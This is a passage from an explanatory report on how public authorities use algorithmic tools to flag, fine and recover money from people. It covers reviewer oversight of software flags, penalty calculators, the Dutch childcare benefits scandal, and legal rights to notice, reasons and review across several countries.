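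Officials rarely report deferring to software. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials who use algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement. The next most common response was to ignore it. But Green cites evidence that people often do not notice how much a score has influenced them, so an official may sincerely describe a decision as her own judgement when the software has largely shaped it.

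### Job centres and traffic cameras

Laboratory participants know researchers are watching them, and they usually have time to think. Records from working systems show what officials do under ordinary conditions, but the records are harder to interpret.

From 2014, software in Polish job centres assigned unemployed people to one of three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could receive. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

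The low figure means that staff seldom corrected the software's final output. They may have accepted it because they were busy or did not want to justify a change to a manager. But they may also have had more influence than the figure reflects, because they interviewed the unemployed person and entered the answers from which the software calculated the profile. An adviser who disagreed with the likely result could have recorded an answer differently instead of overriding the profile.

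*Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* is a wider review of 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025. Putri and Syahrina found that automation reduced officials' discretion most in employment services, which were already highly standardised, and least in policing. The comparison is tentative because only four of the studies covered employment services and only one covered policing.

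Putri and Syahrina also distinguish systems in which an official must approve or reject each recommendation from those that carry out a decision unless somebody intervenes. This affects how to interpret an override rate, the share of software outputs that reviewers change. An official who leaves a file unopened delays the decision if approval is required, but appears to have agreed with the software if the decision proceeds automatically.

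In the Australian state of Queensland, software sorts traffic camera photographs before a person sees them, looking for drivers using mobile phones or not wearing seatbelts properly. The Queensland Audit Office examined the system in *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, the software reduced the number of cases needing human review by 98%, and the audit reports 114,000 fines.

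The 98% measures how much work the software saves, not how accurate it is. To measure how often reviewers disagreed with the software, we need to know how many images they examined and why they rejected some of them, as well as how many fines were issued. Suppose software sorts 1,000,000 images and passes 20,000 to reviewers, who approve 12,000 fines. The reviewers have rejected 40% of the images they saw, so they are clearly doing more than clicking "confirm". Some of the 12,000 fines may still be wrong, for instance because a driver was holding a wallet that looked like a phone.

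Nobody has looked at the other 980,000 images. Missing an offence there can be unfair, even though it does not punish an innocent driver. If the software detects phones less reliably in high vehicles, lorry drivers will escape fines that car drivers have to pay, and the reviewers cannot correct this however careful they are.

### How many wrong flags survive

An authority can estimate how many wrong flags get past its reviewers from three numbers. N is the number of flags, e is the share of them that are wrong, and c is the catch rate, the share of wrong flags that reviewers reject. The number of wrong flags that survive is:

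N × e × (1 − c)

If software produces 100,000 flags and 10% are wrong, reviewers who catch 30% of the 10,000 errors remove 3,000 and leave 7,000. An official has looked at all 7,000 of those cases, but the people affected may still be told to pay fines or debts they do not owe.

Staff in HMRC's child benefit pilot caught a similar share of errors. They removed 527 people after checking wage records. If all 527 were eligible, staff caught about 27% of the 1,938 wrong flags.

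The HMRC staff may have done this check correctly. They could use wage records to clear a parent who had a job in Britain, but not one who was looking after her children at home. The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on the evidence as well as on the reviewer, and more training would not have helped HMRC's staff to clear a stay-at-home parent from wage records.

An authority can also use the formula to compare improvements. To reduce the 7,000 surviving errors to 1,000, it could raise the catch rate from 30% to 90%, which would be very hard, or keep the same catch rate and reduce the share of wrong flags from 10% to about 1.4%. Green would generally start with the software, and these figures support that approach. But as the earlier base-rate example showed, a large share of flags can be wrong even when the software rarely flags an honest person.

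A second reviewer who also catches 30% of the errors that reach her would still leave 4,900 of the original 10,000. This assumes that she notices different things from her colleague. If both rely on the same incomplete file, she may catch almost nothing.

Better software can also make reviewing harder. A reviewer who handles 120 flagged files a day will see about 12 wrong flags if 10% are wrong, but only about one if 1% are. After several weeks of confirming nearly everything, she may well stop looking closely. The authority would still issue fewer wrong penalties, unless its reviewers had been catching a very high share of the errors before, but it should not assume that they will keep catching the same share.

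Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct flags. In the example with 100,000 flags, 90,000 are correct. If reviewers reject 5% of those, they let 4,500 real breaches go. The experiments on algorithm aversion suggest this is a real possibility, so an authority cannot judge reviewers only by how many flags they reject.

### Good software or passive reviewers

A low override rate, like that of the welfare officials who stopped payments in 97 cases out of 100, can mean either that the reviewers are passive or that the software is good. In each of the following examples, reviewers examine 100,000 flags and reject 3,000, without rejecting any correct ones.

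| Share of flags that are wrong | Wrong flags | Catch rate | Override rate | Wrong flags that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 100% | 3% | 0 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 30% | 3% | 7,000 |
| 30% | 30,000 | 10% | 3% | 27,000 |

A higher override rate is not necessarily better. A reviewer who rejected 20% of flags at random would look independent, but if 10% of all flags were wrong, about 90% of her rejections would be mistakes. Green makes a related objection to policies that expect people to disagree with software regularly. If an agency thinks its software needs constant correction, it should improve the software or stop using it. An official target for overrides would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting whichever cases were easiest to reject.

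To find out whether reviewers are catching errors, the agency needs cases in which it knows the right answer. In the West Point experiment, the researchers could tell good decisions from bad ones because they knew which advice was wrong. An agency can do the same with seeded errors, which are wrong flags it places among the real ones without telling reviewers which they are. Airport security software applies the same principle by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

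For example, an agency could prepare 200 files that each contain a wrong flag and the evidence needed to notice it, such as a record of a call in which the claimant reported her wages. If reviewers reject 60 of the flags, the estimated catch rate is 30%. With 200 files, the usual margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the true rate is probably between 24% and 36%. If 10,000 flags are wrong, reviewers will probably miss between 6,400 and 7,600 of them. With only 20 files, the margin would be about 20 points, which would make the estimate nearly useless.

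The seeded files have to contain errors like those the software makes. An agency could base them on decisions it has already reversed, but those come mostly from people who complained, and someone who never opened the letter may have suffered a different kind of error. The agency should also include flags it knows to be correct, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It must also make sure that no seeded file causes a real person to lose money.

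Another method is the blind second decision. The agency takes a random sample of reviewed flags and gives the files to other officials, without the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. Where the two decisions differ, a senior official investigates, perhaps by calling the employer. Suppose reviewers confirmed 970 of 1,000 flags and rejected 30. If the investigation shows that all 30 rejections were right but 70 of the confirmed flags were wrong, the software's error share is 10% and the reviewers' catch rate is 30%.

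This takes more work than seeding because someone has to decide each case again from the beginning. At half an hour per file, 1,000 files would take 500 hours, not counting the time needed to investigate disagreements. But it uses real cases, so the agency doesn't have to guess what the software's mistakes look like and can compare results for different groups to look for selective adherence.

The agency can also test whether the software output is causing the problem by giving the same files to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and showing the output to only one group. If the group without it catches 50% of the wrong flags and the group with it catches 30%, the output is making reviewers worse at finding errors. The agency could then require reviewers to record a preliminary decision before they see the output. Green lists this among the more promising ways to improve how people work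 with algorithms, though he doubts that such changes can solve the whole problem.

Blind decisions do not help if both officials lack the same evidence, because both may reach the same wrong answer. To find out how many of its Robodebt demands were wrong, Centrelink would have needed the payslips for a sample of cases.

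## Fitting the sanction to the person

Even when a reviewer is right to confirm a flag, the penalty that follows can be far too harsh. One claimant may have received €2,000 too much because she forgot to send in a payslip, and another because he forged one. Both failed to give the agency correct information. Whether the two claimants pay the same fine depends on what the law allows officials to consider and what the software allows officials to enter.

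### How software sets the amount

The simplest method is a fixed tariff, in which software looks up one amount for each type of breach, as for a Dutch speeding fine. A formula calculates the amount from several figures, for example as 10% of the unpaid tax plus €5 for each day of delay. A penalty matrix sorts cases by features such as the degree of fault, and each cell contains an amount or a percentage.

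Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2025), the government's explanatory memorandum for a new enforcement bill, describes the matrix Dutch social security uses to fine people who fail to report something that affects their benefit. The fine starts at 100% of the overpaid benefit for intent, 75% for gross negligence, 50% for ordinary fault and 25% for reduced fault. On an overpayment of €2,000, the fine therefore starts at €2,000, €1,500, €1,000 or €500, and the person must also repay the benefit. Software can do the multiplication, but somebody has to choose the degree of fault, which can change the fine in this example by up to €1,500.

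Chinese authorities have built more elaborate calculators, which Liu Xing (2022) studies in *行政裁量中的技术控制*, an article on controlling administrative discretion through technology. In the environment ministry's version, an official enters values for the seriousness of the breach, its consequences and the type of offender. A function turns these values into a grade, which determines the fine, and a final correction can adjust the fine within set limits. In a simplified example, if the law allows a fine of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan and the grade places the fine 40% of the way up that range, the fine is 92,000 yuan. A 10% reduction for cleaning up promptly lowers it to 82,800 yuan.

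A calculator like this can only use circumstances it has fields for. If a factory left waste in the open because a flood had closed the road to the depot, the official may find fields for the quantity of waste and the number of days, but none for the flood. She can either leave the flood out or enter it in a field meant for something else.

### What the Chinese calculators gained and lost

In 2016, police in the city of Bazhong introduced China's first digital system for setting police penalties. Liu Xing reports that none of the cases they closed with it had led to a complaint or a changed result on review. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the claim comes from a provincial newspaper and people may have many reasons not to complain about the police.

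The argument for consistency doesn't depend on Bazhong. Liu Xing suggests that people who receive a small fine care less about the exact amount than about whether others pay the same for the same violation. He also quotes the legal scholar Chen Min, who points out that officials, too, weigh only the circumstances that seem important to them. A program that includes those circumstances may overlook fewer of them than a busy official would.

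Police in Nanjing use a system that also makes penalties harder to manipulate. An officer ticks the relevant circumstances and the system proposes a penalty. If the proposal is not approved, the officer cannot go back and change the ticks to get a different penalty. This stops officers from working backwards from the penalty they want, but presumably it also makes honest mistakes harder to correct.

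Liu Xing uses the Zhuhai traffic case as an example of what can go wrong. Police there said they could not change the 500-yuan fine set on the provincial platform. Shi treated this as technology ruling over officers. Liu Xing criticises the police more, saying they failed to exercise their discretion. He thinks officers come to rely on such systems partly because following the output protects them from blame. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different remedies, because an officer who fears blame will not change the fine even if the platform allows it.

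Liu Xing wants software to compare each proposed penalty with similar cases. If the penalty deviates too far, the software would raise an alert and officials would have to take over. This should catch a fine that is unusually high for its type, but it would probably miss the factory cut off by the flood, because without a field for the flood, both the case and the fine would look ordinary. Nanjing's environmental bureau had a better safeguard for such cases. It compared the system's figure with one that officials reached in a meeting, though no authority could hold a meeting about every late tax return.

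### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax administration paid it in advance based on an estimate and settled the final amount after the year ended. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. In 2013, news that gangs had used Bulgarian migrants to claim Dutch allowances led politicians to demand a crackdown on fraud.

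The tax administration chose whom to check in several ways, including a machine-learning model that gave applications a risk score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk, and considered this unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no explanation of the scores.

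Other investigations began with people. A special team investigated childminding agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and treated their clients as suspects too. In 2014 officials stopped the allowances of about 300 parents who used one agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing what each had done. Parents then had to send in contracts, invoices and bank statements, often without learning which document was missing.

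A small gap in this evidence could cost a family the whole allowance. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 in a year and she was entitled to 90% of that, or €10,800. She should have paid the other €1,200 herself but could prove only €700. A proportionate approach would have accepted the €11,500 in costs she had proved, reduced her allowance to 90% of that, or €10,350, and required her to repay €450. The tax administration instead decided that she had not met the conditions at all and demanded the full €10,800, 24 times as much. Many families faced such demands covering several years at once and owed tens of thousands of euros.

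Officials thought the law left them no choice. Under the act on allowances, a person owed the amount of a recovery "in full", and the act had no hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from a rule when the result was unacceptably harsh. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing approach for years, and district courts mostly followed it. Some officials objected. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

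In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position. It held that the tax administration could base the allowance on the costs a parent had proved, and that it had to weigh the consequences before recovering the full amount. Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions in the meantime, so the act had allowed more discretion than officials and judges had believed. Still, a clearer act would have saved parents from depending on the court to change its interpretation.

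The tax administration also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence and refused them an affordable payment plan. Families lost homes, jobs and relationships. By 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000 in compensation. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 2,000 children from affected families who were placed in care. But when it compared these families with similar ones, it did not find that the scandal had made placement more likely.

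*Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax administration. The government resigned the following month.

A second, broader inquiry published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law") in February 2024, concluding that the state had treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters. According to the Tweede Kamer memorandum, the inquiry also found that an act adopted in 2012 had raised social security fines from 10% to 100% of the overpaid benefit, so the claimant who forgot her payslip faced €2,000 instead of €200. The act set 100% as the maximum, but the accompanying decree made it the standard fine. Officials could reduce the fine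 for people who were less to blame, but the criteria were so narrow that they almost never applied.

In a debate covered by Tweede Kamer's *Ongecorrigeerd stenogram* (2026), a provisional record, one Dutch MP recalled seeing, before entering parliament, that officials always added a fine to claimants' repayments, even for people who had simply forgotten something or who clearly had a mild intellectual disability. Many of them fell into debt.

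Software caused some of the harm in the childcare scandal, but it did not set the most damaging rule, even though people often describe the scandal, like Robodebt, as a failure of algorithms.

| Harm | Main cause | Could better software have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials were more likely to check parents without Dutch nationality | The risk model, and officials who used nationality in their own investigations | Partly |
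| Parents lost payments because of the agency they used | The fraud team's decision to treat clients as a group | No |
| A gap of €500 led to a demand for €10,800 | The act, as the tax administration and the courts interpreted it | No |
| Parents could not repay in affordable instalments | The tax administration's policy towards parents it accused of serious fault | No |

Suppose officials check 100 parents, all with the same €500 gap. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parents owe €1,080,000 in total. Replacing the risk model with a lottery would distribute this debt more fairly but leave the total unchanged. Proportionate repayment would reduce the total to €45,000, but it would not address the unfairness of singling out a parent because of her nationality.

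### The Dutch demand for a "human measure"

After the scandal, Dutch politicians called for enforcement with a *menselijke maat*, or "human measure", meaning that officials should consider the person and her circumstances before deciding how to respond. In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the act on allowances and allowed the tax administration to recover less than the full amount, but wider reform has been slower.

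The bill that the memorandum explains covers social security, including child benefit, state pensions and unemployment benefits. Under the version in Eerste Kamer's *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid* (2026), an agency can issue a warning or a fine when someone fails to report information. It must consider how serious the breach was, how far the person was to blame, and how far the agency caused it. A fine remains the normal response to forged documents or deliberate concealment.

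The agency may waive a fine if the person probably made a mistake, or if there are "urgent reasons", which include consequences out of proportion to the purpose of the decision. The government originally wanted to treat mistakes as part of assessing blame, without a separate test, but the version the lower house passed mentions them expressly. The memorandum leaves "mistake" undefined because agencies feared that any definition would restrict them. A programmer cannot write a rule for an undefined term, so in practice an official will have to decide whether somebody made a mistake.

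The effect of hardship clauses also depends on how courts interpret them. Dutch social security law already had an exception for urgent reasons, but claimants rarely succeeded with it because judges considered only whether the consequences of repayment were unacceptable. In April 2024 the highest court for social security ruled that agencies must also consider what caused the overpayment. The Tweede Kamer memorandum gives an example, based on that case, of a young man with post-traumatic stress disorder who received a disability benefit while he studied and later worked. His mother reported both to the agency, which failed to process the information properly. The agency had overpaid him by €14,400 and must now waive repayment.

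Some of the bill's protections do not require an official to judge anyone's circumstances. In another of the memorandum's examples, a man on benefits starts selling jewellery in January 2021, earns €100 a month and reports it in March. The agency does not adjust his benefit until March 2022. Under the bill, the agency can recover only what it overpaid up to six months after his report, so he owes €800 instead of €1,400. Software could compare the dates and apply this limit to everyone, including people who have never heard of it.

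The lower house adopted the bill on 2 July 2026. It was still before the upper house when BILL's legislation-tracking page, *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid*, was last updated on 27 July. In its advice (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the Council of State supported the bill but warned that agencies would need enough staff to apply it. The bill excludes the childcare allowance and the other allowances under the same act because, the government says, these have their own system of supervision and enforcement. This exclusion means that the best-known victims of harsh enforcement would gain nothing from the new rules.

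A separate bill would strengthen citizens' protection in the General Administrative Law Act, which applies to most Dutch authorities. After the 2024 inquiry recommended reforming the act, MPs also asked for a right to make mistakes and for understandable language, according to a debate reproduced by 1848, a parliamentary monitoring service. The reform has stalled, and Heerma (2026) told parliament in June, in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages because the government had to take more account of what agencies could manage.

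### France's right to make a mistake and warnings for first breaches

France went further in 2018, when an act "for a state at the service of a society of trust" created a general *droit à l'erreur*, or right to make a mistake. If someone breaks a rule for the first time or makes a factual error in a declaration, and then corrects it on her own initiative or when the authority asks, the authority may not punish her by fining her or withholding a benefit. It can still punish bad faith and fraud, but it has to prove them.

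For example, a claimant who enters her net wages instead of her gross wages can correct the figure without a fine, though she must repay any overpayment. The Dutch bill is weaker, because it says only that the agency "may" waive the fine for a mistake. But the French right has wide exceptions, including for breaches of rules that directly protect health, safety or the environment. Official guidance also excludes late declarations, one of the most common mistakes, on the grounds that nobody can undo a missed deadline.

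Since 2021, a narrower rule in China's penalty law has let an authority choose not to punish a first breach if it did little harm and the person corrected it promptly. The tax authority in Liaoning province extended this leniency to 41 kinds of tax matter, according to a news report that Liu Xing cites. It also uses software to calculate penalties for routine breaches such as late filing. Software can easily check whether a breach is the taxpayer's first and whether she has since filed, so it can apply a lenient rule as consistently as a harsh one, provided somebody writes the rule.

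A warning for a first breach also belongs to the lower part of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, in which the authority becomes stricter only if persuasion fails. The Tweede Kamer memorandum cites research that warnings work for a large share of people. The risks are that some people will assume they can break the rules once without a penalty, and that a warning may count against somebody who did nothing wrong. The memorandum treats an ordinary warning as having no legal effect, so a claimant normally cannot appeal against it, but she can if the agency's policy makes a later fine depend on it.

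### Ranchordás on empathy and its limits

In *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (2022), the public law scholar Sofia Ranchordás makes a broader argument for forgiving mistakes. She defines empathy as the ability to relate to others and understand a situation from several perspectives. She thinks officials used to make up for the complexity of government forms by occasionally overlooking a first mistake, and that automation is removing this leniency. This mainly hurts people who struggle with forms because of poverty, disability, age or a personal crisis.

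She proposes that authorities consider people's different needs when they decide whether to automate a service, and design forms and assistance accordingly. After an automated decision, they should look for information the system missed and, within limits, forgive mistakes made in good faith. For the claimant who forgot her payslip, this might mean a form already filled in with her employer's figures, and later a chance to correct it without a fine.

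Even in 2022, Ranchordás did not want empathy to lead to regular exceptions. *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* (Ranchordás, 2024) develops this into an objection to relying on individual treatment. Many people cannot deal with digital government without help, and some never apply for benefits they are entitled to. An exception is of little use to someone who does not know about it or cannot ask for it. She adds that frequent exceptions conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law. She wants authorities to pay more attention to how technology affects people's ability to use their rights in the first place.

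The childcare scandal supports her argument. A hardship clause could have helped parents who understood the demand, found a lawyer and kept their papers, but proportionate repayment would have helped all the parents without anyone having to ask. Her criticism of longer deadlines is less convincing, because a longer deadline for everyone is also a general rule that helps people who never ask. No general rule would have dealt fully with the case of the young man whose mother had reported his income, because the reasons for waiving his debt included his illness and the size of the sum.

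### One late declaration under two rules

Suppose a tax authority charges €300 for any return more than 14 days late. A self-employed hairdresser who owes no tax files hers 20 days late. Under a fixed tariff, software compares the filing date with the deadline and sends her a demand for €300. It would do the same if she had been seriously ill, if this was her first late return in ten years, or if she could not afford to pay.

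Suppose the authority adds three steps. If a taxpayer has not been late in the previous three years and has since filed, the software sends a warning instead of a fine. Otherwise, the software sends a proposed fine and gives her four weeks to explain. An official cancels the fine if she had a good excuse. If she had none, the official can still reduce the fine when paying it would leave her unable to meet basic costs.

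If this is the hairdresser's first late return, she gets a warning, pays nothing and does not have to tell anyone about her private life. If she was also late two years ago, she receives a proposed fine of €300. If she came down with pneumonia on the day of the deadline, recovered 12 days later and filed eight days after that, the official accepts her excuse and cancels the fine. If she just forgot, she has no excuse, and the official looks at what she can afford. She has €40 a month left after rent, food and existing debts, so he reduces the fine to €120 and lets her pay it over three months.

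These extra steps need relatively few staff. Suppose 100,000 people file late each year and 70,000 of them are first offenders. The software sends those 70,000 warnings instead of fines, so the authority gives up €21 million. If one in five of the other 30,000 replies to the proposed fine, officials have 6,000 explanations to read. At half an hour each, that takes 3,000 hours a year, the work of about two full-time officials.

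Suppose those officials find that 2,000 people had a good excuse. The other 24,000 who received a proposed fine did not reply, and they pay the full €300. If one in ten of them had an equally good excuse, the authority fines 2,400 people whom it would have excused if they had replied.

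## Notice, reasons and the way to reach a human

Giving people four weeks to explain a late return does not help those who cannot understand the letter or do not realise they have anything to explain. Suppose a cleaner earns €1,200 a month and receives a benefit that falls by 50 cents for every euro she earns. Her employer pays her April wages late, so two months' pay arrives in May. The benefit depends on when she did the work, and she has correctly declared €1,200 for each month. The welfare agency's software finds €2,400 in the payroll data for May and does not account for the lack of pay in April. It sends her a demand for €600 in overpaid benefit plus a 50% fine, €900 in all.

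She owes nothing and could prove it with one payslip. Whether she sends it, and whether it helps, depends on what the letter tells her, how soon the agency takes the money and who reads her reply.

### Learning that software was used

If the cleaner knows that software compared two figures, she can look for a wrong date or a payment in the wrong month. But she may assume the late wages have already been considered if she thinks an official has read her file and found her dishonest.

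French law requires an individual decision based on algorithmic processing to state this expressly, even if an official made the final decision. A decision made by software alone is void without this statement. If the person concerned asks, the authority must also explain how far it relied on the algorithm, which criteria the program used and how it weighted them, according to De Bellis in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, a comparison of eleven legal systems.

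The duty has an exception for the prevention and investigation of offences. De Bellis expects the exception to stop people accused of tax or benefit fraud from seeing the source code, and the French commission on access to administrative documents has already taken that view. The code of administrative procedure applies the same exception to the notice, so a person could receive the notice with a routine decision about a housing grant but not with an accusation of fraud.

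Finland's general law on automated decisions took effect in May 2023 and allows them only where a matter needs no individual consideration, according to *Automated decision-making*, a page by the pension insurer Varma. Finland's Legal Register Centre, which enforces fines, tells people when it has decided their matter automatically and how to request a review of an unfavourable result.

Sometimes the authority sends no letter. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* discusses a hypothetical restaurant owner, based on a real Dutch case, who applies online for pandemic aid. On the last page, she reads that she does not qualify. She cannot correct the form or submit it again, and when she contacts the office, staff tell her the page was a formal refusal. Nobody has given her a reason, so she cannot tell whether she was ineligible or had made a typing error. If a debt notice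 appeared in the same way, the time limit for appealing might start before she knew the authority had decided anything.

### Reasons she can use

A vague reason such as "Our records show undeclared income" does not help the cleaner find the mistake. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice considered what a useful explanation must contain.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she could not afford it. The firm told her that certain social and demographic data had counted equally towards her score. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the information she received, including the score, indicated very good credit standing, so it contradicted the assessment it was supposed to explain.

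An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought that the woman who had been scored needed to see her own data, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the explanation.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, summarises a less technical standard, under which the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the woman can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it.

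A good explanation for the cleaner would be, "Your employer reported two payments in May, and we treated both as wages for work done in May. If one was for April, you owe nothing." She would see the mistake at once. But the agency could instead write, "If you had earned €1,200 less in May, you would owe nothing." This also shows her how different data would have changed the result, but it repeats the agency's error. Somebody has to choose a comparison that exposes the assumption behind the decision. Under Robodebt, it would have been useful to tell people that the agency had divided their yearly income by 26.

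The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A firm that wants to withhold protected information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. The dispute concerned a private firm, but the GDPR right at issue also applies to public authorities. EU countries can restrict that right by law for purposes such as taxation and the prevention of crime, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

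The right interpreted in C-203/22 applies only to solely automated decisions, so the cleaner could not rely on it if an official had genuinely reviewed her case. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by also covering decisions that officials make on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

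De Bellis reads Article 86 as not covering fraud detection, because the Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. But that exclusion appears in the entry on credit scoring, and a separate entry covers public authorities that use AI to reduce or reclaim benefits, so a court could decide that the exclusion applies only to credit scoring. The case for applying Article 86 to tax assessments is weaker, since no entry in the list covers them. Even for benefit claimants, Article 86 will probably do little before December 2027, because it depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems.

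Neither right would help the cleaner if an official had reviewed her case and the software only applied written rules, because the decision would not be solely automated and the software would not count as AI. She would have to rely on the older, ordinary duty of authorities to give reasons.

### The source code of BOSCO

Later in 2025 Spain's Supreme Court granted access to source code, but the people seeking it knew how to read code. The foundation Civio had asked for documents about BOSCO, the electricity discount program. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results in February 2019 but refused the code, and two lower courts upheld the refusal, according to Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025).

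The government relied on intellectual property, which Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls an "excuse", and on security. A government IT official had warned that an attacker who studied the code could find an unknown weakness and reach personal data, including whether an applicant had a disability or had suffered gender-based violence. The state's lawyer also argued that BOSCO was only a tool, and that applicants could challenge the resulting decision in the usual way whatever the program did.

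On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court overturned the earlier rulings and held that Civio should receive the code. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against an authority. Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, calls the judgment a turning point.

A widow could appeal against her own refusal, but nothing in her file would show that BOSCO rejected every widowed person in her position. This is a weakness in the argument that BOSCO is only a tool. Civio discovered the fault without the code, but having the code would allow outsiders to check that the program contains the conditions in the law. As a fallback, Civio requested only the part of the code that makes the decision. An authority with a serious security concern could start by publishing that part. With a learned model, even the whole code would reveal little without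 the model's internal numbers and information about its training data.

The two judgments therefore help different people. The cleaner needs two sentences about her wages, while an organisation that suspects the agency has made the same mistake with thousands of claimants needs the rule for assigning payments to months.

### Before the money goes

A hearing takes place before the authority has committed itself to a decision and before the person has lost anything, whereas in a review an official must decide whether to withdraw a decision already in force.

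If the agency sends the cleaner a proposed demand and she replies with her payslip, no debt arises. Suppose instead that it issues the demand immediately and deducts €150 a month from her benefit. If a review takes four months, she will have lost €600 by the time she wins. The agency will refund it, but she may have fallen behind with her rent, and the refund will not cover her landlord's late fees.

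Suspending collection during a dispute makes a later review almost as good as a prior hearing. It also eases the pressure to give up, since a person who is short of money may accept an instalment plan for a debt she does not owe. The Council of Europe treats suspension as the norm, whereas Dutch drivers must pay security before their case can go to court.

Authorities worry that people will appeal just to delay payment or will disappear with the money. At 4% interest, waiting four months for €900 costs the agency €12. If one debtor in 20 disappeared in that time, the average loss would be another €45 per debt. The agency could charge interest to people who lose their appeals, and ask a court for permission to collect early from someone who is hiding assets. The risk is greater when a company owes €2 million and is moving its money abroad.

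A hearing before every parking fine would mean sending millions of extra letters, mostly to people who have nothing to add. For a standard fine, a prompt review with collection suspended is probably enough. An agency should hold a hearing before it accuses a claimant of fraud, because withdrawing the accusation later does not undo the harm if the agency has already told the claimant's employer or bank.

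### Reaching an official who can correct it

The cleaner now calls the agency. If the person who answers can see only the amount and the due date, the call won't help her. She needs someone who can open the payroll entries, accept the payslip, cancel the debt and stop the deductions, or transfer her to a colleague who can.

Some people cannot argue their own case, even to a sympathetic official. De Bellis discusses an Idaho court ruling on software that calculated support for adults with developmental disabilities. The state had called the software's workings a trade secret. The court held that this violated the applicants' right to due process, and it also required the state to make sure a human representative could help them challenge the results. Unlike a reviewer, the representative helps applicants make their case and does not decide it.

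According to De Bellis, France, Germany and the Netherlands require internal review before a tax dispute can go to court. The Dutch authority must reconsider the whole decision, using the facts at the time of the review. In her tax example, Austria allows no internal review, so the taxpayer must go straight to the Federal Fiscal Court.

De Bellis observes that internal review is becoming the place where a human explains an automated decision. An authority that once gave its reasons with the decision may now give them only after a complaint. She presents this as part of a trend towards stronger human oversight. But the cleaner would have to object before learning why the agency wanted €900, and a claimant who paid without objecting would never find out.

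Winning in court may not settle the dispute either. In the tax example, German and French courts can set the correct amount themselves, while Dutch and British courts would usually send the case back. If the authority then runs the same payroll figures through the same software, it may issue the same demand again. A court that sends a case back should therefore say which assumption was wrong and require the authority to correct it before deciding again.

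### Three cases in eleven legal systems

De Bellis compared legal experts' predictions of how three hypothetical cases would end in Austria, China, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the UK, the US and the EU itself. Real courts might decide differently, but the experts all answered questions about the same facts.

| Case | What the person faces | Where legal systems differ |
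|---|---|---|
| Tax assessment | Extra tax and a fraud penalty, with no reason except the algorithm's result | Whether the flaw is missing reasons or missing evidence, and whether the court can set the right amount |
| Welfare-fraud detection | A demand to prove she was unemployed or repay the benefit with a penalty | Whether she can see how the algorithm works, and whether an association can join the case |
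| Predictive policing | A warning that he may be a hooligan, then a ban from sports events | Whether he can challenge the warning itself, and what damages he can claim |

The taxpayer has the strongest case, because a court could annul her penalty in every system. The only reason the authority gave was that her income and tax were the same as the year before. The experts on Italy, Spain and the Netherlands relied on the missing reasons, while those on Germany and Estonia relied on the missing evidence. This difference could matter in practice, because an authority can fix poor reasons by writing better ones but can't fix missing evidence that way.

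The benefit claimant is worse off because the agency asked her for proof and she has not supplied it. Most of the people the algorithm flags are non-citizens, but a German court would not consider discrimination until she proved she was unemployed. If she were charged with fraud, the prosecution would have to prove its case. In the UK and the US, the agency's request for documents would count in its favour, even though it puts the burden of proof on her.

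She would also struggle to find out why the algorithm had flagged her. Dutch courts have let the state keep risk models secret so that people cannot adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. But in 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud, partly because the secrecy prevented the court from checking whether the intrusion into private life was proportionate. An authority that keeps its model secret may therefore lose the right to use it. In Austria and the Netherlands she could probably obtain statistics on how many non-citizens the system had flagged, which might be more useful to her than the code.

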